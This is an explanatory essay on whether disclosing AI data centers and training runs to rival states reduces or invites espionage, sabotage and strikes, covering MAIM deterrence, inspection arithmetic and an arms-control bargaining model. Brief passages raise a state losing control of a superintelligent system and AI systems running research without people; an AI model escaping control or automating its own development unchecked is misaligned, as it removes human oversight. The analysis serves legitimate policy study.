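# Does Transparency About AI Facilities Make Them Easier to Attack?

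## What is the dilemma of disclosing AI facilities?

In arms control, the transparency–security trade-off is the problem that information showing a state is keeping an agreement can also help its rival in a conflict. Researchers now study the same problem in frontier AI, which means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A government that fears a rival's AI program may want to know where the rival's facilities are, what happens there and how good the models have become, but much the same information would help a government sabotage the facilities, bomb them or copy their methods.

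In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a case that shows both uses. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and to let the other side monitor it. A training run is the weeks or months of calculation that produce an AI model. Both countries could still build models as fast as they like, but each would have warning, so a sudden leap by the other would be less of a surprise. AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A technical office jointly controlled by the two governments would compare those records with inventories of chips and ask for access when the evidence pointed to a violation.

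If this works, each government learns that the other's declared runs took place and were roughly the declared size. It also learns something about secret runs, because a country has only so many chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the more computing power the declared work accounts for, the less remains for undeclared work.

But a monitor needs detailed information to check the declarations. It may ask how many chips a site holds, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. Daley argues that the monitor could also use the answers to work out how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. Even a series of bare confirmations could show how often the laboratory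 runs experiments. Daley uses the term "collateral inference" for learning something beyond compliance from data that a state supplied to show compliance. A cautious state also has to consider what a rival could learn later, since the rival can keep the data and analyze it again with better tools.

The two countries have agreed to something much more modest. In September 2026 they settled on a dialogue about AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Yet even talks this limited reveal information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported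 the view of former US officials that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing may see that as a reason to be wary of them.

### What an AI facility holds

An AI data center is a site with specialized chips and the power and cooling they need. The clusters behind frontier models have hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, and it depends mainly on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A training run combines compute with data and algorithms to produce model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to a user's input. Someone who copies the weights can use the model and remove its safeguards. The same chips may also serve customers,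 intelligence analysts or the military, so a busy site is not by itself evidence of a training run.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make models better or cheaper to build. They can be worth more than any single model because they carry over to the next one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, cites a historical trend in which better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to about a third of its previous level each year. Methods also leave few physical traces, and many can be developed with too little hardware for satellites to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less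 computing capacity than eight high-end chips provide.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give two reasons a rival might want to stop a state from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and gain so large a military advantage that it could decide whether other states survived. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that begins with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly make the model worse than its builders expected, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. Physical strikes, which hit data centers in 2026, are a further escalation that Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary for this purpose.

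Governments have thought this way about nuclear programs. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s, and that the Stuxnet computer worm targeted Iran's uranium enrichment. Whether AI would provoke the same response depends on how decisive an advantage leaders expect it to give a rival, since few governments would risk a war over a slight one.

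### Location, schedule, capability and methods

A state could separately disclose where its chips and data centers are, when large training runs will start and finish, what its models can do, or how its developers build them. Daley's imagined agreement mainly covers schedules, but an inspector needs to know where the chips are to check a schedule, and may learn the developers' methods by watching a run closely.

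| What a state discloses | What it can reassure a rival about | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Known chips have not gone to a hidden project | Where to direct spying, sabotage or a strike; which sites serve the military |
| Schedule | No large run is about to produce a surprise | How fast the state can mobilize compute, and when an interruption would cost it most |
| Capability | The models remain below a level that the rival considers dangerous | How far ahead or behind the state is, and where its models are weak |
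| Methods | A run used only permitted techniques, and its size is a fair guide to its result | Algorithmic secrets that the rival can copy |

Treaty designers ask for the location of chips more often than for the timing or size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports on the use of compute, and four would require an authority's approval before a training run begins. Location is also what an attacker most obviously needs. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces that consider AI chips crucial to their power will not want a rival to know where all the chips are, though a commercial operator may mind much less. As a partial remedy, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers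 away from sensitive military installations, so that close monitoring of the data centers intrudes less on the installations.

Disclosing capability is unusual because its effect depends on how capable the model is. Evidence that a model is ordinary gives a rival less reason to attack, but evidence that it is close to something dangerous may give the rival more, even if the state disclosed it honestly. A weak state has a different reason to stay silent because, as Harack and colleagues note, an inspection might reveal that it has been bluffing about its power.

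These kinds of information also stay useful for different lengths of time. A data center stays where it is for years, and a rival that has learned a method can use it indefinitely, but a schedule is useful only until the run ends. States could declare their runs afterwards, when there is nothing left to interrupt. However, rivals would then get no warning, and the developer may already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

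### Who receives the information

A state can disclose its AI facilities to a rival, to a neutral body or to the public. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives nuclear precedents for the first two. Washington and Moscow shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases with each other under the INF, START and New START treaties. Nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

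A neutral body can report a verdict while withholding the details. Daley's joint technical office would work partly in this way. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, goes further and proposes a secure data center, overseen by both sides, where software would check a state's records and release only the result. This protection depends on how secure the body itself is. Scher assumes that the inspecting authority might draw its staff from the signatory countries, and a rival's intelligence service would have strong reasons to recruit those people or break into their computers.

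Publishing details about AI facilities reveals them to rival countries, terrorists and commercial competitors alike. It also lets customers, citizens and outside researchers check a company's claims, which is why nobody proposes ending publication altogether. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish public documents, such as the "system cards" that describe a model, from private reports to regulators under new rules in California, New York and the European Union. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) also calls for a balance between public transparency and detailed sharing with "trusted actors". This works within a country, but rival countries lack an actor they both trust, so a confidential report to a regulator in California does not reassure the Chinese government.

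A state can monitor a rival unilaterally, without its help, by satellite, espionage or public records, or cooperatively, through the rival's declarations, records, sensors or visits. Harack and colleagues find that unilateral methods can show the broad shape of a program, such as its investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what the chips are calculating. A state therefore reveals little by declaring a building that its rival has already photographed and identified, but it may reveal a great deal by opening up the calculations inside.

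The two kinds of monitoring also reinforce each other. Daley warns that even a narrow compliance report can provide evidence about a laboratory's schedule when an analyst compares it with power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) had already argued more generally that technologies that improve monitoring do not always make arms control easier, because they can increase the harmful information a state gives up as well as the useful information. She and the political scientist Andrew Coe have analyzed that trade-off formally.

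### Why neither secrecy nor openness is safe

If a state hides its AI program, its rival has to guess about it, and a rival that expects a wrong guess to be catastrophic will tend to assume the worst. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that if countries merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rumors of a rival fortifying its data centers could alone cause alarm. Opening the program removes some of the guesswork, but the rival also learns where to aim, when an attack would matter, and what is worth stealing.

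A compromise between disclosure and secrecy may be unstable. In Daley's account, fear of collateral inference leads a state to hand over less data, which leaves its rival less sure of its compliance. The rival then asks for more access, which revives the original fear. Better analysis can catch more violations, but it also makes the inspected state more nervous about every record it supplies. Daley reasons from the history of arms control because no comparable AI agreement exists, and the argument depends on both governments wanting warning. A government that expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to sign.

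Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The threat works only if states can see such a bid coming and disable it, and Hendrycks and colleagues say transparency into data centers would help keep the standoff stable.

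## Why might openness make sabotage less likely?

The best-known argument for disclosure starts from the claim that states will threaten a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone builds a policy around the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues think states have a motive because they fear for their own survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states also have the means, because frontier AI depends on data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most laboratories is lax. A government that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, so it has less reason to try.

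Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts beforehand, when it judges that a rival's project is an imminent threat. A country that is only running a chatbot service could therefore lose a data center because a foreign intelligence agency misjudged its purpose. Advocates of MAIM want transparency largely to prevent such mistakes.

### Measures to steady the standoff

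Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on the steps of escalation and to know that each side is ready to take them. Otherwise a government might mistake a limited cyberattack on one AI project for the opening of a wider war. They also name an activity that would justify sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next.

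Another measure is to build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people and probably provoke milder retaliation, but for those same reasons it could even become more tempting. Remote siting also doesn't correct a rival's mistaken belief.

Transparency into data centers addresses a state's belief that a rival's AI project threatens it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on espionage alone. Inspectors would try to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from data centers that serve consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. For the longer term, they propose that an AI system examine code and commands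 on site and release only a verdict, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak other details. In principle, the software could reveal nothing else. No such AI inspector exists yet, and they expect it to be most useful in the far future, when AI development needs less hardware in one place.

### How a false alarm could lead to an attack

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. American officials conclude that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. They activate their sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. Several things have to go wrong before the stockpiling leads to an attack, and a different disclosure could help prevent each one.

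The chips could be for either purpose. China could clear this up by showing what the chips are being used for, while revealing where they are would help much less.

American analysts also have to use a chip count to estimate what China's models can do, and they will tend to assume the worst. Results from agreed tests of China's best models would narrow the range of estimates, though the results would soon go out of date. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that even developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities, and that further work after training can extend them considerably.

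Leaders who receive an alarming estimate can still wait for more information, unless they think they will soon lose the chance to act. Arnold describes how this fear can reinforce itself when each government expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and so wants to attack first. Advance notice of large training runs, and of any move toward fully automated research, would give Washington a better idea of how long it could wait. A guarantee of regular access would also help, because a government that expects to know more next month has less reason to risk an attack now.

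Leaders who decide to act must still choose how. If both governments have discussed the steps of escalation, Washington can start with a warning or a demand for an inspection, and Beijing can recognize when a response is limited. But some actions would still be hard to interpret. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if China launched its long-range missiles at the United States, Washington seemingly could not know that they were non-nuclear.

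### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that states build 1,000 large AI data centers, 50 of them in secret preparation for a bid for dominance. A suspicious pattern of chip purchases and power use appears in 45 of these dangerous cases, but also in 190 of the harmless ones. A rival that sees the pattern should therefore put the chance that a project is dangerous at 45 in 235, or about 19%.

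Suppose the rival's leaders think that letting a dangerous project succeed would be ten times as bad as carrying out an attack, and that an attack would certainly work. They will attack whenever the chance that the project is dangerous is above 10%, so they attack all 235 times, and 190 of those attacks are mistakes.

Now suppose the state opens suspicious sites to inspection. The inspectors clear nine out of ten harmless projects, but they also mistakenly clear one in five dangerous ones. They clear 171 harmless projects and 9 dangerous ones, so the chance of danger after a clean report is 9 in 180, or 5%, and the rival doesn't attack. Among the sites that fail, 36 are dangerous and 19 are harmless, so the chance of danger is about 65%, and the rival attacks.

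| | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless projects attacked, out of 950 | 190 | 19 |
| Dangerous projects attacked, out of 50 | 45 | 36 |
| Dangerous projects missed, out of 50 | 5 | 14 |

Inspection prevents nine-tenths of the mistaken attacks, but the rival leaves more of the dangerous projects alone because it trusts some clean reports that are wrong. The benefit also depends heavily on how much leaders fear losing. If they think a successful dangerous project would be 25 times as bad as an attack, they will attack whenever they put the chance of danger above 4%, and a clean report no longer brings it below that. To prevent those attacks, inspectors would have to catch nine out of ten cheats, which would lower the chance of danger after a clean report to about 2.6%.

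What the inspectors learn could also lower the cost of an attack. If it halved that cost, the original threshold would drop from 10% to 5%, and a state with a clean report would be exactly at that threshold.

### Can rivals see enough?

Arnold doubts that they can, and expects both false alarms and missed projects. Watching chips, compute and data centers, the obvious targets, may miss progress that comes from better algorithms or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model for considerably less than American frontier models cost, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. An inspector in a data center could have measured the size of DeepSeek's training run and still missed the methods that got so much capability out of it.

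AI development is hard to monitor because a breakthrough might arrive before intelligence agencies understand what they are seeing, and because at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Arnold also worries that spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its methods, and that a state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread false information understating its progress.

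Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would frighten states in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that without cooperation it would plausibly drive them to escalate early or by mistake. They say most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. With inspections, states could draw finer lines over time, or draw them earlier and leave a wider margin.

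This answers part of Arnold's objection. Giving up MAIM would not make a rival's laboratories easier to see. But states may still see too little for MAIM to be safe, and a government that has prepared sabotage and announced its willingness to use it may act on a mistake it would otherwise have had time to correct.

In the RAND Corporation commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expect each side to watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its program to avoid sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed, they argue, so it might as well continue and hope it isn't attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat could still push a determined state toward less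 dangerous methods and make it devote resources to protection. They think the threat would help even if it only slowed the race.

Abecassis argues that the plan is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival that crosses a red line, but they may need those inspections to tell whether the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with what states can already learn by espionage and adding verification later. That seems workable while laboratories remain easy to spy on, but much less so once they are secure. Abecassis would prefer a red line that is easier to observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. This would halt much useful AI development along with the dangerous kind.

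Delaney has tried to estimate how likely this dynamic is when the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. China would have to expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70%) and then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgment and treat the steps as largely independent, but they are a useful check on the claim that MAIM is how the world will work. Delaney adds that even if the standoff emerged, its survival would depend crucially on verification, because each side would otherwise feel pressure to break out first.

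Openness might help even without a threat behind it. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Washington would be open about its own posture, gather as much intelligence as it could on China's progress, and make US AI infrastructure harder to destroy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small advances, so that no single moment would justify a strike. If that is right, most alarms about a sudden leap would be false, and information that dispelled them would be valuable with or without a threat.

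### Visible and vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other. In most arms control, a state's greater exposure to attack is an unwanted side effect of inspection. MAIM depends on that exposure, because nothing would restrain the owner of a project that nobody could disable. A report that reassures China about an American data center also helps preserve China's ability to disable it later.

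A sound argument for accepting vulnerability is that a government confident it could stop a rival's AI project next month has less reason to stop it now, because it doesn't fear losing the chance. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses and so left themselves open to retaliation. They warn against fortifying data centers because a rival might strike before the work was finished.

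Mazarr thinks this reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his account, peace held because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so a first strike gained nothing. Under MAIM, a first strike is supposed to work. A rival that can reliably disable an AI data center may also use that ability for purposes unrelated to superintelligence. Delaney observes that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan, and in such a war Beijing could use the records that once reassured it to choose targets.

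The state under inspection may not want to remain vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe an opposite strategy in which the United States would protect its data centers, promise massive retaliation, and deliberately make it hard for rivals to judge how advanced its AI is or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on red lines. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also seeks stability through AI infrastructure that can survive an attack, though such protection creates its own verification problems.

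Protecting AI projects against some kinds of attack but not others could be worse than protecting them against all or none. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney accordingly lists a policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, which is not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and have milder options than bombing. The same weakness would also let rivals steal the models. It is hard to imagine a government asking a company to do this, or a company agreeing to it.

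### When the truth is alarming

In the cases so far, the rival has wrongly believed that the state was close to a decisive lead, and better information has helped. But a state's records might confirm that it is close to one. In the invented example, inspection exposes 36 dangerous projects, and the rival attacks all of them. A supporter of MAIM would count these cases as successes, because the prospect of exposure should have stopped the state from starting, but the state that allowed the inspection would disagree.

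In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) distinguish two causes of war. States may fight because they misjudge each other's power or intentions, a problem that full information would solve. They may also fight because one of them is about to become much stronger and cannot bind itself to behave well afterward. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that such a shift can lead to war even when both sides have full information. A peaceful settlement may be better for both today, but the declining state expects the rising one to break it later, when the declining state would have a worse chance of winning a war.

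Suppose the United States proves to China that it will have a decisive advantage in six months. China then knows that the threat is real and how long it has to act. Patell and Guest list doubts that could keep a rival from attacking. It may not be sure that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Being candid about capabilities could remove the first two doubts without easing the fear about American intentions.

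The United States would then have to reassure other countries about what it will do with its power. Patell and Guest discuss public promises that would carry a heavy penalty if broken, and rules written into the AI systems to protect other countries' sovereignty. They admit that such commitments are difficult if everyone is certain the United States will gain the advantage alone. A penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a country that dominates the world, and its next leaders may want different things. They hope real governments will be less certain, so that a modest increase in trust could be enough to keep them from attacking.

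Openness reassures rivals most when they are roughly even, or when any lead looks temporary. Delaney argues that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches a given level first. A state that pulls far ahead has a growing reason to stop disclosing, but by then stopping may be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state fortifies its program and refuses transparency despite repeated warnings, others will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. Once inspections are routine, canceling one could cause the alarm they were meant to prevent.

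## When does monitoring expose a state too much?

Rivals could in principle avoid the expense of an arms race by negotiating the outcome it would produce, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like, and argues that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn how to defeat them. Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to find out when this problem makes any agreement impossible. The model covers weapons in general, but in frontier AI "arming" could mean secretly completing a training run that an agreement forbids.

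### How the model works

Two states bargain over how to divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. One of them, here the builder, might arm. The other, the monitor, wants to prevent that. They bargain again and again, and each period goes as follows:

1. The monitor attacks, which ends the game, or offers the builder a share of what they are dividing.
2. The builder opens itself to monitoring or stays closed. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also leads to conflict.
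3. If the builder has accepted, it decides whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows at once, because the builder wants to use its new power to bargain for more. If it fails, the monitor may still detect it before the next period. The chance of detection is *t* when the builder is open, and lower when the monitor has to rely on its own spies and satellites.

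An "attack" can be an invasion, a limited strike, support for a coup, economic sanctions or a matching arms buildup. Each is a way for the monitor to preserve its power at some loss to itself, so they are all represented the same way in the model. Sabotage of a data center would also fit this description.

Each state compares any offer with what it expects to get from a conflict. Once the builder has armed, it would do better in a conflict and the monitor would do worse. Monitoring has the opposite effect, since inspectors may recruit informants, identify targets or notice weaknesses in the builder's other forces.

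In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that, without an agreement, the builder stays closed only because openness would weaken it in a conflict. The monitor would take advantage of that weakness by offering less or by attacking. The builder isn't trying to hide its weapons program, because the monitor already knows that it will arm. A closed data center is therefore weak evidence of a forbidden project.

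### A floor and a ceiling on openness

In an agreement, the builder promises not to arm, and in return the monitor gives it a larger share than it could get by fighting. An agreement that relies on cooperative monitoring must meet two conditions.

The monitoring must be good enough to deter secret cheating, which sets a floor on openness:

δ[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here δ is the discount factor, which measures how much a state values the next period compared with this one. *S* is the surplus from keeping the agreement, which is the total value of peace minus what the two states would get if the agreement collapsed after the monitor caught the builder. A builder that cheats loses this surplus if the attempt succeeds, because success is public, or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices. The right side is what the builder hopes to gain. The builder's value is *N* once armed and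 *P* when punished, so it gains *N* − *P* if the attempt succeeds, and it loses *k* whether or not it succeeds.

The monitoring must also not make an attack too attractive to the monitor, which sets a ceiling:

1 + δM + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*M* is what the monitor would get from a conflict while the builder is open. *C* is what the builder would get if the agreement ended and it was closed again but had not yet armed. The right side is the total value of peace, which has to be large enough to keep both states from openly breaking the agreement. The monitor could do so by attacking with what its inspectors have learned, and the builder by expelling the inspectors and then trying to arm. The 1 is the value the states share in the current period, before either move takes effect. If the left side is larger than the right, no division of the total satisfies both states.

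More openness raises *t*, which helps with the floor, but it also tends to raise *M*, which can make an agreement too transparent to survive.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that permanent peace is worth 10 in total. An attempt to arm lowers the builder's payoff by 0.1 and has a 0.3 chance of succeeding each period. The monitor can't detect anything unless the builder cooperates. A conflict while the builder is closed and unarmed is worth 4.5 to the monitor and 4 to the builder. Once the builder has armed, a conflict is worth 1 to the monitor and 8 to the builder.

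Without an agreement, the monitor attacks immediately. A builder left in peace to arm would expect at least 5.57, and the monitor wants at least the 4.5 it can get by fighting. These add up to 10.07, more than the 9.73 that remains after the expected cost of arming. The monitor therefore ends up with 4.5 and the builder with 4, and the conflict destroys the 1.5 that an agreement could have saved, called the surplus *S*.

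A promise without monitoring would not stop the builder from cheating. With no chance of detection, the left side of the floor condition is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.5, or about 0.41, which is less than the right side, 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 − 0.1, or 0.98.

Now suppose the builder becomes transparent enough that the monitor detects a failed attempt with probability *t*, and that this also moves *s* times *t* of conflict value from the builder to the monitor. Here *s* measures how severe the transparency–security trade-off is.

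If *s* is 0, the inspectors learn nothing militarily useful. The floor condition becomes 1.35 × (0.3 + 0.7*t*) ≥ 0.98, which holds when *t* is at least 0.61. There is no effective ceiling, so any level of openness from 0.61 up is acceptable.

If *s* is 0.5, the floor rises to 0.71. Fighting is now worth more to the monitor, so the agreement has to give it a larger share, which leaves less for the builder. Successful arming is still worth 8 to the builder, so cheating is more tempting. There is now also a ceiling on *t* of about 0.82, above which the monitor would rather attack. To keep the builder from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, the agreement has to be worth at least 5.09 to it, which leaves at most 4.91 for the monitor. The monitor's conflict value is 4.5 + 0.5*t*, which passes 4.91 when *t* is about 0.82.

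If *s* is 2, the ceiling drops to 0.21, while the floor would be 1.42, which is impossible for a probability.

| Severity of the trade-off (*s*) | Least openness that deters cheating | Most openness that is safe | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 2 | Not achievable | 0.21 | No |

Agreement becomes impossible when *s* passes about 0.57. At that point, complete openness would reduce the builder's conflict value of 4 by only about a seventh. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows that inspections can be unacceptable even if they wouldn't leave a state defenseless.

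Better spying can make an otherwise unworkable agreement work. Suppose the monitor's satellites and agents catch 55% of failed attempts, and only the additional openness from inspections gives away military secrets. Even with *s* at 2, an agreement then works if inspections raise the chance of detection to between about 69% and 76%. If the satellites and agents caught 61% on their own, the states would need no inspections.

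In this model, extra vulnerability from inspections never makes an agreement easier, although supporters of MAIM want AI projects to stay vulnerable. The added vulnerability makes punishment harsher, which should discourage cheating. But the monitor also has to receive a larger share to keep the peace, and this cancels or outweighs the benefit.

Coe and Vaynman also analyze a version in which both states can arm and inspect each other, which is closer to the position of the United States and China. An agreement is possible only if the trade-off is mild enough for both states. A government that could safely open its own data centers to inspection may therefore fail to reach an agreement because its rival's are more sensitive.

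### Why a strong temptation need not prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman show that, in the model, states can always agree to give up a weapon if inspections reveal nothing of military use. This holds even if the weapon would let either state win outright, however much the builder would gain by cheating and however slowly the monitor would respond.

Suppose the inspections are perfect. If the builder starts to arm, the monitor finds out at once and responds just as it would have without an agreement. That response may be slow and bad, but the agreement hasn't made it worse, so the monitor has lost nothing militarily by signing. As long as the agreement lasts, neither state has to arm or fight. Both are strictly better off, so the agreement can still benefit both if the inspections are slightly imperfect.

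In the example, suppose the value of being armed rises from 8 to 8.5. With *s* at 0, the builder needs closer watching, so the floor rises from 0.61 to about 0.75, but an agreement is still possible. With *s* at 0.5, the floor rises to 0.88 while the ceiling falls to 0.52, and an agreement is no longer possible. The higher value of being armed prevents an agreement only because the inspections also expose the builder.

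The result depends on how often the monitor can look. Coe and Vaynman assume it looks often enough that the builder has only a small chance of arming between looks. With the original numbers and *s* at 0, the agreement fails if that chance is above about 40%, even when the monitor detects every failed attempt, because too many attempts succeed before it can react. An AI project could pose the same problem if its last stage took less time than governments needed to meet and decide.

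Some writers on AI still regard a very large advantage for the winner as a barrier in itself. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe say that their proposal for governing AI would work only if the first state to reach human-level AI gained no massive advantage it could use to eliminate its adversaries, and if any secret lead were short. Their view is compatible with the earlier result, because no real inspection of a data center would be both instant and harmless to the inspected state.

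### Secrets in the same place

How much an inspection gives away depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Assembling a bomb is a small, quick job that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. To be as confident of catching assembly as of catching production, inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would also see a great deal unrelated to the ban.

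How much monitoring exposes also depends on what other secrets the state keeps at the site, which Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets. In one of their hypothetical states, civilian companies own the relevant plants and a free press already reports on the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors would learn little that was both new and dangerous. In another, the military owns the plants and helps keep the government in power, so inspectors might learn about corruption or dissent in the military as well as its weapons. The second state may refuse an inspection that the first would accept, even if neither is cheating.

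American AI data centers have mostly resembled those of the first state, because private companies own them. The US Army is now moving some of this computing onto its bases. 李 reports in *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power") that the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop a data center at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne to develop one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, at a cost of about $2 billion each. The companies get to use the land and provide the Army with computing power in return. In the long term, the Army plans to have sites that combine commercial computing with processing of sensitive military data. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the Army invited proposals for nine other bases in November 2026, with 25-year leases.

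A Chinese inspector would have to enter an American military base to count the commercial chips at such a site. The chips would be no harder to count than before, but the visit could reveal much more. In terms of the example, putting a data center on a base raises *s*.

Sharing a site with other civilian computing causes a different problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computing because inspectors could not estimate AI work from a building's power use if other power-hungry machines ran there too. Sharing a site therefore lowers *t*, the chance of detection. To be equally sure, the monitor would have to ask for more intrusive access, which is likely to expose more secrets.

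### Telling military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come from the same production process, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly a state can convert one into the other. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, the monitor needs more information to detect cheating.

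Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspections reveal more when use is widespread, because equipment that the agreement doesn't cover contains the same technology and is often near the equipment being inspected. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check compliance with a limit on armed drones may also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, and where. Nuclear technology has few uses and is mostly kept separate, so a nuclear inspector learns little about a country's ability to fight without nuclear weapons.

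Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases to sort by these two properties.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 cases) | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often manage without them or restrict them. Example: warships (16 cases) |
| Hard to distinguish | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can often accept close inspection. Example: nuclear fuel production (6 cases) | A "dead zone" where both problems are severe. Examples: cyber weapons, modern satellites (5 cases) |

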